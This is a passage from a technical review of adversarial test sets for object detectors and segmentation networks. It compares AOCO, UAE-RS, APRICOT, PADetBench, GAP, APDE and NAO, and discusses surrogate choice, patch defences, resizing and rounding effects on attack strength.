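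The early paper describes the second task as semantic segmentation, but the scores are for instance masks. All three models first detect objects and then draw a mask inside each detected box, so an attack that hides the box also removes the mask, even if the part of the network that draws masks is unharmed. An attack on detection should therefore lower these scores, which makes them weaker evidence that the attack works against segmentation itself. A network that labels every pixel without detecting boxes, such as DeepLab, would be a harder test.

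### Later use of RAD and AOCO

Later papers have used the RAD attack as a baseline for new attacks, but there is little sign that anyone outside the original group has evaluated models on the AOCO test set.

One of those papers, *Gradient-guided hierarchical feature attack for object detector* (2024), introduced GHFA, which distorts a detector's features. It balances the distortion across feature maps of different resolutions, because earlier feature attacks concentrated on the low-resolution ones. Yahn and colleagues reproduce the paper's scores for two transformer-based detectors in a table that calls the attack GHFD. All the attacks used an epsilon of 16.

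| Attack | Steps | DETR, ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 50 | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| UEA | 50 | 28.5 | 50.7 |
| R-AP | 50 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| RAD | 10 | 27.2 | 47.2 |
| GHFA | 50 | 12.7 | 42.3 |

RAD removed about 35% of DETR's mAP and 17% of the other detector's, assuming the 2024 paper's copies of both detectors were as accurate on clean images as those that Yahn and colleagues tested. AOCO caused much larger losses, around half, in most of the older detectors. On DETR, RAD beat DAG by only 1.4 points and did worse than R-AP. But RAD had only ten steps and the others had 50, so the comparison may understate RAD's strength.

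Yahn and colleagues attribute the weak results of RAD and similar attacks to surrogates unlike the targets. Their own attack, computed directly on each detector with half the epsilon, reduced DETR to 4.1 and the Swin-L detector to 7.3.

None of these figures is an AOCO score. Yahn and colleagues describe RAD as using Faster R-CNN as its surrogate, while the AOCO images were generated with YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN. All nine detectors in the original AOCO results are convolutional, so how DETR or any later transformer would perform on the set is unknown. Testing one would mean running it on the 5,000 detection images and on clean photographs resized to 416 pixels, to measure how much of the drop in score comes from resolution alone.

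## Test sets of aerial images, patches, photographs and unmodified images

AOCO is hard for unseen detectors because perturbations computed on two surrogates transfer to them. Other released sets may be hard for different reasons. A printed patch can look like an object to almost any detector, whichever model it was made on, and an unaltered photograph may show something rare in the training data. The meaning of a low score therefore depends on why the set is hard.

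### Aerial images

Xu and Ghamisi (2022) released UAE-RS with *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*. It is built much like AOCO, with one surrogate for each task.

| Task | Source of the images | Images | Surrogate | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification, 21 classes | UCM, aerial photographs | 1,050 | ResNet18 | Mixcut-Attack |
| Scene classification, 30 classes | AID, from Google Earth | 5,000 | ResNet18 | Mixcut-Attack |
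| Semantic segmentation, 6 classes | Vaihingen, aerial photographs | 5 | FCN-8s | Mixup-Attack |
| Semantic segmentation, 8 classes | Zurich, satellite images | 5 | FCN-8s | Mixup-Attack |

Among the ten segmentation images, those of Vaihingen, a town in Germany, average about 2,500 by 1,900 pixels, and those of Zurich about 1,000 by 1,000. The labels are the original annotations.

Both attacks begin with a virtual image made from ten training images. Mixup-Attack averages the ten pixel by pixel, while Mixcut-Attack stacks ten horizontal strips, one from each. The attacker then perturbs the input so that its features in the surrogate's first pooling layer resemble those of the virtual image. With f for the feature values in that layer, x̃ for the virtual image and x′ for the adversarial example, the attacker maximises

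L = −Σ f(x′) · log( f(x′) / f(x̃) ) + β · L_CE

The first term grows as the two sets of features become more alike. L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, summed over all pixels for segmentation, and β is a small weight. The attack takes five steps and uses momentum.

Xu and Ghamisi chose an early layer because they expected different networks to compute similar features there. They illustrate this with one image passed through three networks, but their attack results are better evidence. When the attack used FCN-8s as the surrogate and targeted only the classification loss, another network, SegNet, mislabelled 24.6% of the Vaihingen pixels. Adding Mixup-Attack's feature term raised this to 70.2%, and adding momentum raised it only slightly further, to 71.6%. SegNet labelled most of the attacked Vaihingen pixels as low vegetation and most of the Zurich ones as buildings, which might happen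 if the whole image took on the features of one blurred picture.

The table gives the segmentation results as mean F1 scores in per cent. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is a class's precision and R is its recall. It is never lower than IoU, and an IoU of 0.50 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

| Model | Vaihingen, clean | Vaihingen, UAE-RS | Zurich, clean | Zurich, UAE-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8s (surrogate) | 82.2 | 22.0 | 79.9 | 40.5 |
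| FCN-16s | 69.7 | 27.0 | 66.3 | 34.8 |
| FCN-32s | 69.5 | 35.0 | 66.3 | 32.3 |
| DeepLab-v2 | 77.0 | 34.1 | 74.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepLab-v3+ | 84.4 | 14.6 | 82.5 | 62.6 |
| SegNet | 78.7 | 17.8 | 75.6 | 35.6 |
| ICNet | 80.9 | 41.0 | 78.9 | 59.8 |
| ContextNet | 81.2 | 47.8 | 77.9 | 63.7 |
| SQNet | 81.9 | 39.1 | 76.3 | 55.3 |
| PSPNet | 83.1 | 21.4 | 77.6 | 65.4 |
| U-Net | 83.6 | 16.1 | 80.8 | 56.6 |
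| LinkNet | 82.3 | 24.4 | 80.0 | 48.7 |
| FRRNet-A | 84.2 | 16.8 | 80.5 | 58.2 |
| FRRNet-B | 84.3 | 28.0 | 79.3 | 67.3 |

Five unseen networks score lower on the Vaihingen images than the surrogate does, so the surrogate has no special disadvantage there. The networks' ranking on Vaihingen is almost unrelated to their ranking on Zurich. PSPNet comes tenth of 14 on Vaihingen and second on Zurich, and the rank correlation between the two sets of attacked scores is −0.02. Each set comes from five images of one city, so neither ranking is likely to hold for aerial images in general.

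Xu and Ghamisi suggest that networks using context from the whole image resist the attack better, and point to ContextNet. But PSPNet and DeepLab-v3+ also gather context over large regions, and both are among the five lowest-scoring networks on Vaihingen.

In the classification half, the surrogate does score lowest. ResNet18's accuracy falls to 3.0% on UCM and 0.02% on AID, while the 15 unseen classifiers score between 17.1% and 40.8% on UCM and between 6.2% and 23.5% on AID. These are large losses, since nearly all the classifiers exceed 90% on clean images. However, there is no noise control, and the paper gives epsilon as 1 without stating the pixel scale, so the damage is hard to compare with AOCO's.

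### Photographs of printed patches

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) tested adversarial patches that, unlike perturbations stored in an image file, had to remain effective after being printed and photographed. They computed 60 patches, a circle and a square for each of ten COCO classes on each of three surrogates: Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, SSD with MobileNet, and RetinaNet with ResNet-50. Each patch is meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. To make the patches robust, they optimised them over random COCO backgrounds, with random positions, sizes and rotations.

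APRICOT is a set of 1,011 photographs of printed patches, with between 10 and 42 photographs of each patch. Twenty volunteers each received three patches, printed about 25 cm across on matte card, and photographed them with their phones in at least five public places. The labels mark the patch but not the ordinary objects around it, so nobody can compute a normal mAP from them.

Braunegg and colleagues counted how often a detector reported something at the patch. A detection counted if its confidence was above 0.30, its box had an IoU of at least 0.10 with the patch, and the box was at most twice the patch's size. The table gives the share of photographs with such a detection and, in brackets, the share where the detector reported the intended class.

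| Patches made on | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on SSD | Tested on RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 43% (17%) | 15% (0%) | 34% (5%) |
| SSD | 39% (14%) | 20% (6%) | 30% (4%) |
| RetinaNet | 33% (1%) | 15% (0%) | 29% (3%) |

In APRICOT, how often a patch succeeds depends more on the target detector than on the surrogate. Patches made on RetinaNet fool Faster R-CNN slightly more often than they fool RetinaNet itself. This might be due to transfer, but a brightly coloured card might also cause false detections whatever is printed on it. The detectors often reported square patches as televisions, handbags or books, and round ones as umbrellas or frisbees, so the reported class depended on the card's shape. APRICOT has no photographs of cards with a non-adversarial pattern, which would have shown whether the adversarial patterns caused the false detections.

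One of the group's own experiments strengthens this doubt. A network trained to find patches, with squares and circles of Gaussian noise as its examples, detected the APRICOT patches with an average precision of 0.936, compared with 0.943 for a network trained on real adversarial patches. The patches are evidently conspicuous for reasons that have little to do with the attack. The bracketed figures are therefore better evidence of transfer, and they are at most 5% for five of the six pairs in which surrogate and target differ.

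#### What the camera adds

Printing shifts colours, and a photograph adds shadows, blur and perspective. Braunegg and colleagues also pasted the patches into COCO images digitally, which shows how much less effective the patches are in the real world. Faster R-CNN predicted the intended class for patches made on it in 50% of the digital images and 17% of the photographs.

The pasted patches were also larger. They covered 5% to 25% of the image, whereas the photographed patches typically cover about 2%, less than the smallest size the group had optimised them for. Pasted patches that covered less than 10% of the image produced the intended class only 7% of the time, compared with 15% for photographed patches in the same size range. Size alone could therefore explain the whole drop in detections of the intended class. It doesn't explain the drop in detections of any class, which fell from 80%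 to 41% for these small patches.

The photographers also left much uncontrolled. Nobody measured the viewing angle on the spot, so three annotators estimated it afterwards, and they agreed on only about 70% of the photographs. About 94% of the photographs show a small patch, and only 17 show a large one. In roughly a quarter, the card is not flat. Each patch appears in different places, with no matching photograph of the same place without it, so location may explain any difference in how well the patches work.

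APRICOT is now used to test defences as well as detectors. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which introduced the defence SAC, added a pixel-level mask of each patch to the dataset and corrected the bounding boxes.

### Repeating a scene in simulation

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan et al., 2024) adds the missing controls by running the experiment in CARLA, a driving simulator. It applies the textures from 23 published physical attacks to simulated vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs. For the vehicles and pedestrians, it renders every combination of three objects, ten weather conditions, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations, or 7,200 images per attack. It also renders the same views once without an attack and once with random noise. Images of the same view therefore differ only in what covers the object, which would be very hard to achieve with outdoor photographs.

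They tested 48 detectors on these images and scored them mainly by recall, on the grounds that a hiding attack succeeds when a detector misses a true object. Their success rate is

1 − (recall under attack) / (recall on clean images)

Averaged over attacks, detectors lost up to half of their recall for vehicles and less than a fifth for pedestrians. ACTIVE, a camouflage pattern for cars, had a success rate above 70%, while some other vehicle attacks stayed below 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest that vehicle attacks do better because they are optimised over a car's whole surface, whereas most attacks on person detectors are flat patches that work from only a few directions. Their formula compares each attack with the clean views, not the noisy ones, so the result includes any loss that an arbitrary pattern on a car would cause.

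All of the textures come from earlier work, so for most of the 48 detectors this is a test of transfer. Among one-stage detectors, EfficientNet, the YOLO models and RTMDet performed best under attack, which Lian and colleagues describe as superior robustness. But they also note that the attacks lag behind recent detectors, so a detector may do well only because it is unlike the older models on which the textures were optimised. This may also have happened with DINO in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues. The 7,200 images show only three objects in three places, so they cover far fewer than 7,200 scenes.

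### Patches pasted into stored photographs

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAP, a larger set of patched images, along with a defence also called NAPGuard. GAP has 9,266 images, made by applying 25 types of patch to photographs from COCO and from INRIA-Person, a set of pictures of pedestrians. It is mainly used to test networks that find patches. *SpaNN* (2025) describes GAP as having three levels of difficulty, based on how hard it is for a patch finder to generalise to each type of patch. An image at the hardest level therefore need not be especially damaging to an object detector. The NAPGuard network is trained on the easiest level, so only the other two test it on unfamiliar patches.

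Test results also depend on the photographs to which patches are added. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* ran the patch detector NAPGuard on patched images from five datasets. NAPGuard's average precision was 99.5% on INRIA-Person but only 43% to 58% on the other four, which have higher-resolution images. On those, it often missed small patches or marked only part of them.

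Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, used the ten patches from ImageNet-Patch, which Pintor and colleagues had computed on three image classifiers. They applied each patch to 2,000 photographs from COCO and 2,000 from ImageNet, producing 40,000 patched images. They also added three kinds of noise to the test images, producing another 48,000. A detector can fail on these images only if the patches transfer from classification to detection, the patches cover something important, or the noise causes the failure.

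| Detector | Clean mAP | With patch | With patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.9 | 33.6 | 20.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 15.9 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.9 | 47.5 | 34.7 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 19.4 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.7 | 41.5 | 25.5 |

With the patches alone, every detector lost between 8% and 9% of its mAP. A loss this uniform would be expected if the patches only covered parts of objects, and testing random patches of the same size would show whether they do anything more. Kumar and Agarwal conclude that the combination of patch and noise transfers to object detection, but their detection results have no column for noise alone, so the larger losses from the combination may be due entirely to the noise. The set includes 4,800 images with noise and no patch, half of them from COCO, so anyone with the set could test the noise alone.

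#### A patch for each detector

APDE stores patches that Zheng and colleagues computed on each of 11 detectors, so researchers can test those 11 without relying on transfer. Eight of the 13 attacks run on all 11 detectors, which gives 88 patches, and the other five add six, for a total of 94. Three of the eight are versions of one method, T-SEA, and differ only in how they update the patch, so the attacks are less varied than 13 separate methods would be.

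Zheng and colleagues selected 1,000 photographs containing people from the test images of INRIA-Person and COCO, resized or padded them to 416 by 416 pixels, and placed each hiding patch on every labelled person. They placed patches that imitate a person on photographs without people. The set has 1,000 images per patch, or 94,000 in total, but nearly all of them show the same 1,000 scenes. Software recorded each patch's box and mask as it placed the patch.

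The 11 detectors find people with an average precision of 30.7% on their own patches, down from 92.7% without patches. Deformable DETR falls from 92.2% to 4.6%, while YOLOv7 falls only from 95.6% to 65.1%.

A new detector's score still depends on transfer, which can be uneven. For example, one stored patch imitates a person and was made on YOLOv2. Zheng and colleagues scored it by person AP, where a higher value means a stronger attack. It reached 35.4% on YOLOv2, 23.4% on YOLOv3, 10.6% on Faster R-CNN and 1.8% on Mask R-CNN. A tester could run a new detector on all the patches and report the worst result. APDE could also be used to measure transfer directly, because it has patches from the same eight attacks on each of 11 detectors. Running every detector on the other ten detectors' patches would fill in an 11 by 11 table for each attack.

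### Finding a patch and restoring the detection

Zheng and colleagues built APDE to compare defences. Most of the nine defences in the table find a patch and then cover it. The figures are average precision for people, in per cent, over the 11 detectors and their own hiding patches. The last column shows the lowest result for any detector and patch.

| Defence | Clean images | Patched images, mean | Patched images, lowest |
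|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | not reported |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

Against these patches, which are not adaptive attacks, the top three defenses are almost level on average, but NutNet has a much better worst case. It uses a network trained to reconstruct clean images and covers whatever that network reconstructs badly. This lowers its score by about three points on clean images, where it sometimes covers harmless background. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a car or a security camera.

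Zheng and colleagues measured how accurately such defences find the patch, using the IoU between the region that a defence covers and the patch's true region. The results did not match the ranking above. NAPGuard found patches far more accurately than any other defence, while NutNet, the best at restoring detections, was only average at finding them.

NAPGuard and NutNet differ by 0.6 points in mean AP, so a comparison on one type of patch better shows the mismatch between locating patches and raising AP. DM-NAP uses a diffusion model to make a patch that looks like a picture of a Pomeranian dog. NAPGuard located these patches more accurately than PAD, with an IoU of 35.0% against 18.6%. But it raised AP for people from 71.2% to 74.0%, while PAD raised it to 84.6%.

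A likely reason is that a patch stops working once enough of its pattern is gone, so a defence doesn't need to cover it exactly. Covering too much also does little harm if the extra area is background, but it is a problem if the extra area is a person. PAD covers a lot of background, which lowers its IoU but not necessarily the detector's AP. But when Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at several distances, angles and light levels, PAD did worse than many of the other defences because it mistook people for patches and erased them.

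The method of averaging IoU also affects the comparison. Suppose a defence exactly covers a 10,000-pixel patch in one image and misses a 100-pixel patch in another. Pooling the pixels of both images gives an IoU of 10,000/10,100, or 0.99, while averaging the two images' scores gives 0.50. Zheng and colleagues report both pooled and per-image IoU, and pooling favours defences that find large patches.

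They conclude that the AP of the attacked object is a better measure than patch-finding accuracy because it agrees closely with defence performance. That agreement is almost true by definition, since they measure defence performance by whether the detector finds the attacked object again. The useful finding is that a high score for finding patches, the usual score on GAP, doesn't guarantee that the detector will work afterwards.

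#### Do natural-looking patches defeat defences?

Defences seem to be less effective against patches that resemble ordinary pictures. PAD raises AP by 37.0 points against T-SEA patches but by only 13.4 points against the natural-looking DM-NAP patches. According to Zheng and colleagues, natural-looking patches differ statistically from other patches, so a defence that has learned what patches look like doesn't recognise them.

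Part of the difference arises simply because the natural-looking patches do less damage. T-SEA patches reduce AP from 92.7% on clean images to 36.6%, while DM-NAP patches reduce it only to 71.2%, leaving less for a defence to recover. Dividing each gain by the AP lost gives a fairer comparison.

| Defence | Share of the loss recovered, T-SEA | Share of the loss recovered, DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | 66% | 62% |
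| NutNet | 56% | 47% |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 13% |
| SAC | 22% | 1% |

By this measure, PAD does nearly as well against the dog pictures as against ordinary patches. NAPGuard and SAC still fail. Both rely on networks trained to recognise patches, which fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation.

APDE also includes two certified defences, which have a mathematical guarantee for patches limited in number and size. With one T-SEA patch in the scene, YOLOv3 had an AP of 69.2% when defended by ObjectSeeker, the stronger of the two, compared with 87.4% when defended by NutNet. Scores on stored patches do not measure the guarantee, which also covers patches that have not been made yet.

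### Unmodified photographs

Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, altered nothing at all. They searched for photographs that a detector gets badly wrong, as others had done for classifiers with ImageNet-A. The result, NAO, has 7,934 photographs with 9,943 labelled objects, and they made it in four steps:

1. Run EfficientDet-D7, trained on COCO, on about 1.9 million photographs from OpenImages, a collection labelled with 600 classes.
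2. Keep every photograph in which the detector made a serious error with a confidence above 0.8. Either it reported an object where there was no true box, or it found a true box and gave it the wrong class. This left 43,860 photographs.
3. Ask five people to check each error and discard photographs with wrong labels or with objects that were blurred, partly hidden or merely pictures of objects. About 18% remained.
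4. Label all objects from COCO's 80 classes afresh, because the OpenImages labels are incomplete.

Missed objects play no part in the selection, because Lau and colleagues found them too common in crowded scenes.

The errors tend to involve things that COCO rarely shows. COCO has no class for fish and few underwater photographs, and the detector labels a shark as an aeroplane. It also labels a coin as a clock and a moth as an umbrella. Lau and colleagues compared image features across the datasets and found that NAO photographs cluster where COCO has few examples. When they pasted objects onto six other backgrounds, the detector's confidence hardly changed. Swapping small pieces within an object's box, which destroys its shape but keeps its texture, also lowered confidence only modestly. The detector seems to rely on texture and parts and to ignore the background.

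An unseen detector thus fails on NAO because it learned from the same incomplete set of photographs, not because of perturbations or surrogates. All seven detectors in the published results were trained on COCO. A detector trained on a collection with many sharks might do well on many of these images.

The table gives mAP. The last column ignores detections that match an object outside COCO's 80 classes, such as the shark, instead of counting them as false positives.

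| Detector | COCO | NAO | NAO, other classes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 (made the selection) | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

Much of the difficulty comes from objects that the detectors had no correct label for. In the last column, Faster R-CNN scores higher on NAO than on COCO. NAO has 1.3 labelled objects per photograph and COCO's validation set has 7.4, so the drop in mAP is only a rough measure of how much harder NAO's images are.

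#### Selection by one model's errors

Choosing images by one detector's mistakes puts that detector at a disadvantage. Suppose two detectors each fail on 10% of photographs, and their failures are unrelated. On a test set of the photographs that the first gets wrong, the first will fail every time and the second 10% of the time, although the two are equally good. A copy of the first detector trained from a different random start would probably also do better than the original on this set.

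NAO shows signs of this bias. EfficientDet-D7 scores 4.1 points higher than the smaller D4 on COCO but 1.4 points lower on NAO. Still, the failures of different detectors are clearly related. RetinaNet was not used to select the images, yet it lost 72% of its mAP, compared with 75% for D7. Most of these photographs are hard for any detector trained on COCO, and the bias matters mainly for close comparisons and for any comparison that includes D7.

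Lau and colleagues point out that D7 is far more accurate than Faster R-CNN on COCO but about equal to it on NAO, and conclude that newer detectors are no more robust. However, D7's errors were used to select the NAO images. Comparing Mask R-CNN with D4 avoids using D7, although D4 is a related model and may make some of the same mistakes. D4 is 11.4 points better on COCO and 0.2 points worse on NAO, which supports their conclusion. If other classes are ignored, however, D4 is also 5.0 points better on NAO, a smaller lead than on COCO. Repeating the selection with Mask R-CNN's errors and comparing the two rankings would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of D7.

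#### Is "adversarial" the right word?

Lau and colleagues defend the term by arguing that an attacker who wants a detector to fail doesn't need to compute a perturbation or have access to the model, because a suitable ordinary photograph will do. This threat is real, since a person could, for instance, upload such photographs to get past an automatic filter.

Nobody arranged the scenes in NAO to deceive a detector, and its images have no clean versions for comparison and no perturbation budget. Searching existing photographs also differs from the optimisation behind an adversarial example, which looks for the worst image near a given one. The label "natural adversarial" can also obscure ordinary causes of difficulty. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) argued in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that ImageNet-A is hard largely because of its cluttered or unusual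 backgrounds. When they used detection models to reduce the influence of the background, accuracy rose well above that of the corresponding classifiers.

"Model-selected natural images" would be a more accurate name for the images in NAO. A low score on NAO shows that a detector generalises badly to objects that were rare in its training data. Training on more varied photographs might well fix that, but there is no reason to expect such training to protect the detector against a perturbation computed to make it fail.

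## Choices in building and scoring a test set

Building AOCO, UAE-RS and APDE raised the same practical questions, and the alternatives were rarely tested. Someone building a new set has to choose surrogates and attacks first, then an image size and file format, a perturbation budget, controls and scores. Published experiments are relevant to each choice, although most had another purpose.

### Surrogates

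A test set made on one surrogate favours models unlike that surrogate. Chen and colleagues ran RAD on three surrogates and scored the same nine detectors each time, and their results show how large this effect can be. The table gives box mAP on COCO, and the last column is the mean for the six detectors that never served as surrogates.

| Images made on | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | Mask R-CNN | Mean of the six others |
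|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 33.4 | 38.1 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.7 | 16.3 | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| RetinaNet | 6.1 | 2.3 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | 24.2 | 25.7 | 1.1 | 31.5 |

Of the three surrogates, Mask R-CNN looks the most robust on images made on either of the others and the weakest on images made on Mask R-CNN itself. The choice of surrogate also biases the scores of models that were not surrogates. YOLOv3 scores 24.2 on the Mask R-CNN images but only 6.1 on those from RetinaNet, which is also a one-stage detector.

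Using several surrogates reduces this bias, and a few may be enough. Xie and colleagues added up DAG perturbations from different networks and tested the sums on an R-FCN detector with a 101-layer ResNet. Single perturbations lowered its mAP by 3 to 6 points from 80.2%, sums of three by 11 to 15 points, and the sum of all four by 15.7. The fourth network therefore added only 0.7 points to the best sum of three, a difference that means little on a test of 110 photographs. (Under a fixed epsilon, the surrogates would have to share the budget.)

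A surrogate's design is a poor guide to how well its perturbations will transfer. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested TOG in both directions between SSD512 and a Faster R-CNN with the same backbone, VGG-16. Perturbations made on SSD512 cut the Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 67.4% to 36.0%, while those made on the Faster R-CNN cut SSD512's mAP only from 79.8% to 78.1%. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, perturbations from the large YOLOv8x transferred best. A pilot run on a few hundred photographs would show how well each surrogate works for a particular attack.

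The pilot should use the same score as the finished set. In the table, Mask R-CNN has a box mAP of 29.3 on images made on RetinaNet and 20.4 on images made on YOLOv3, so the YOLOv3 images are the stronger attack. Chen and colleagues report the opposite order for mask mAP, with 11.6 for RetinaNet and 17.9 for YOLOv3. The two RetinaNet results are hard to reconcile, because Mask R-CNN draws its masks inside its boxes and its box and mask scores differ by only four points on clean photographs. The two experiments may have used different settings. Until someone reruns them, the case for RetinaNet as a surrogate for segmentation is weak.

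At least one surrogate should be a detection transformer. The benchmark by Winter and colleagues did not use one as a surrogate, and none of its attacks transferred well to DINO with Swin-L. In contrast, the perturbations that Jayasundara and colleagues made on DETR worked well on DINO with ResNet-50.

#### Models to hold out

A builder also needs detectors that play no part in making the images, to check that the attack transfers. A held-out detector is too easy a test if it has the same backbone as a surrogate used to make the images. OSFD, for example, transfers especially well between detectors that share ResNet-50. The held-out models should include at least one whose family, backbone and pre-training all differ from those of every surrogate.

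The builder should also split the held-out detectors into two groups, one for choosing attacks and one that stays unused until the images are final. A builder who tries ten attacks and keeps the one that most harms the held-out detectors has fitted the set to those detectors, much as EBAD fits its images to the model it queries. Only the second group's scores are a fair estimate of transfer to unseen models.

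### Attacks with different aims

A test set with one kind of attack can rank two models in the wrong order. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned copies of YOLOv3 on images from different attacks and tested each copy on several others. The table shows mAP (%) on VOC2007 for two of these attacks, OSFD, which is designed to cause any error, and EBAD (epsilon 50), which is designed to cause a wrong label.

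| YOLOv3 fine-tuned on | Clean images | OSFD images | EBAD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

The second model would score almost 20 points above the third on a test set made only with OSFD, but 12.5 points below it on one made only with EBAD. Winter and colleagues conclude that developers should train on a mixture of attacks with different aims. The same figures also support testing on a mixture and publishing a separate score for each attack, so that one weakness doesn't disappear in the average.

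These results also show how quickly a fixed test set can become ineffective. The copy trained on EBAD images scores 70.0% on weaker EBAD images and 68.7% on clean ones. A new attack computed on that copy would be unlikely to raise its score above the clean result, so the test images were probably made using the original YOLOv3. If so, the rise from 8.3% to 69.1% on OSFD images shows that the detector learned to handle stored images of that kind. The results don't show how well it would handle a new OSFD attack computed on its own weights.

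Even ordinary training can raise a detector's score on adversarial images. Fine-tuning on clean VOC photographs left YOLOv3's clean mAP at 75.8% but raised its mAP on EBAD images with an epsilon of 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%. The original model was trained only on COCO, so training on photographs from the same source as the test images apparently helped. Comparisons between detectors are more reliable when all of them were trained on the same dataset.

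### Image size and software

Most detectors resize a photograph before processing it, and many attacks, including AFOG, perturb the resized copy. Winter and colleagues used AFOG to attack DETR directly, with a maximum change of 30, and measured an mAP of 13.23% at the attacked size. When they resized the attacked images to the photographs' original dimensions, DETR scored 66.56%, compared with 80.3% on clean photographs. Resizing therefore reduced the loss from 84% of the clean mAP to 17%.

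Resizing weakens fine-grained perturbations the most, because it usually computes each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. If a perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next, halving the image averages each +8 with a −8 and removes the perturbation, whereas a change of +8 across a whole patch of sky stays at +8.

Chow and colleagues measured how resizing affects four attacks on a Faster R-CNN. They made the adversarial images at one size, resized them, and ran the detector at the new size. The table gives mAP in per cent on PASCAL VOC.

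| Attack | Made at (pixels) | 300 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.3 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| TOG | 600 | 50.2 | 15.1 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| DAG | 600 | 62.9 | 46.6 | 2.8 | 31.0 | 13.8 |
| R-AP | 600 | 58.5 | 57.0 | 4.8 | 53.2 | 50.1 |
| UEA | 300 | 3.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 16.3 | 17.3 |

R-AP looks almost as strong as DAG and TOG at 600 pixels but does little at every other size. Enlarging images generally damaged the perturbations less than shrinking them, which discards fine detail. Chow and colleagues resized by copying the nearest pixel instead of averaging because they found this preserved the perturbations better. Ordinary resizing may therefore weaken them more than the table shows.

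A builder can avoid much of this by treating resizing as the surrogate's first layer. The gradient then passes back through the resizing to the original photograph's pixels, and the adversarial image keeps the photograph's dimensions. Each new detector will still resize the image in its own way, so the attack should also vary the image size while computing the perturbation, as dynamic scaling does for segmentation.

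The software used to run a detector also matters. Winter and colleagues used TOG to attack the YOLOv3 model in TOG's own code, then tested the resulting images on that model and on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used detector library.

| TOG attack | YOLOv3 in TOG's code | YOLOv3 in MMDetection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Hiding objects | 17.22 | 66.87 |
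| Inventing objects | 37.09 | 68.15 |

Two models with the same name can thus behave very differently. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software, because the two copies have different weights and were probably trained on different photographs. But even on TOG's own model, the hiding and inventing attacks were much weaker than in the tests by Chow and colleagues. In those tests, attacks with the same aims cut the average precision of every class to almost zero on a YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone. The clean score was also lower than for their YOLOv3 with DarkNet-53 (78.72% against 83.43%), which suggests that the reproduction used different test images or prepared them differently. A builder should therefore record the exact weights, the library version and every preprocessing step, and try the finished images on a second implementation of each surrogate.

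### Rounding and compression

An attack computes perturbations with fractional values, but the usual image formats store whole numbers. According to *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), these include JPEG, PNG and BMP, while TIFF, RAW and OpenEXR can hold fractions but are rare in machine learning. Rounding to the nearest whole number changes a value by at most 0.5, with a root-mean-square change of about 0.29 if the fractions are evenly spread.

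The effect of rounding depends on the size of the perturbation. AOCO's average change of 6.47 is more than 20 times the rounding error. Perturbations from DAG, Xie and colleagues' method, have a root mean square of only 0.2 to 0.4 per colour value, about the same as the error, and rounding removes any change below 0.5 to a whole-number pixel value. DAG clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 255 but has no rounding step, so anyone who saves its images as PNG files should measure the attack again.

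*Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that, for classifiers, rounding pixel values made almost no difference to large perturbations. It could, however, push an image with a small perturbation back to the correct side of the decision boundary, especially when an iterative attack had stopped just beyond it.

Two methods can repair the damage that rounding does to an attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) rounds the image and, if this weakens the attack, searches for improvements by changing one pixel value at a time. It counts an attack as successful only if the image still works after rounding, and a test set should do the same. *DMS* uses the gradient to choose whether to round each value up or down, so that rounding raises the loss where possible. On image classifiers, this preserved attacks better than rounding every value to the nearest whole number, always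 up, or always down.

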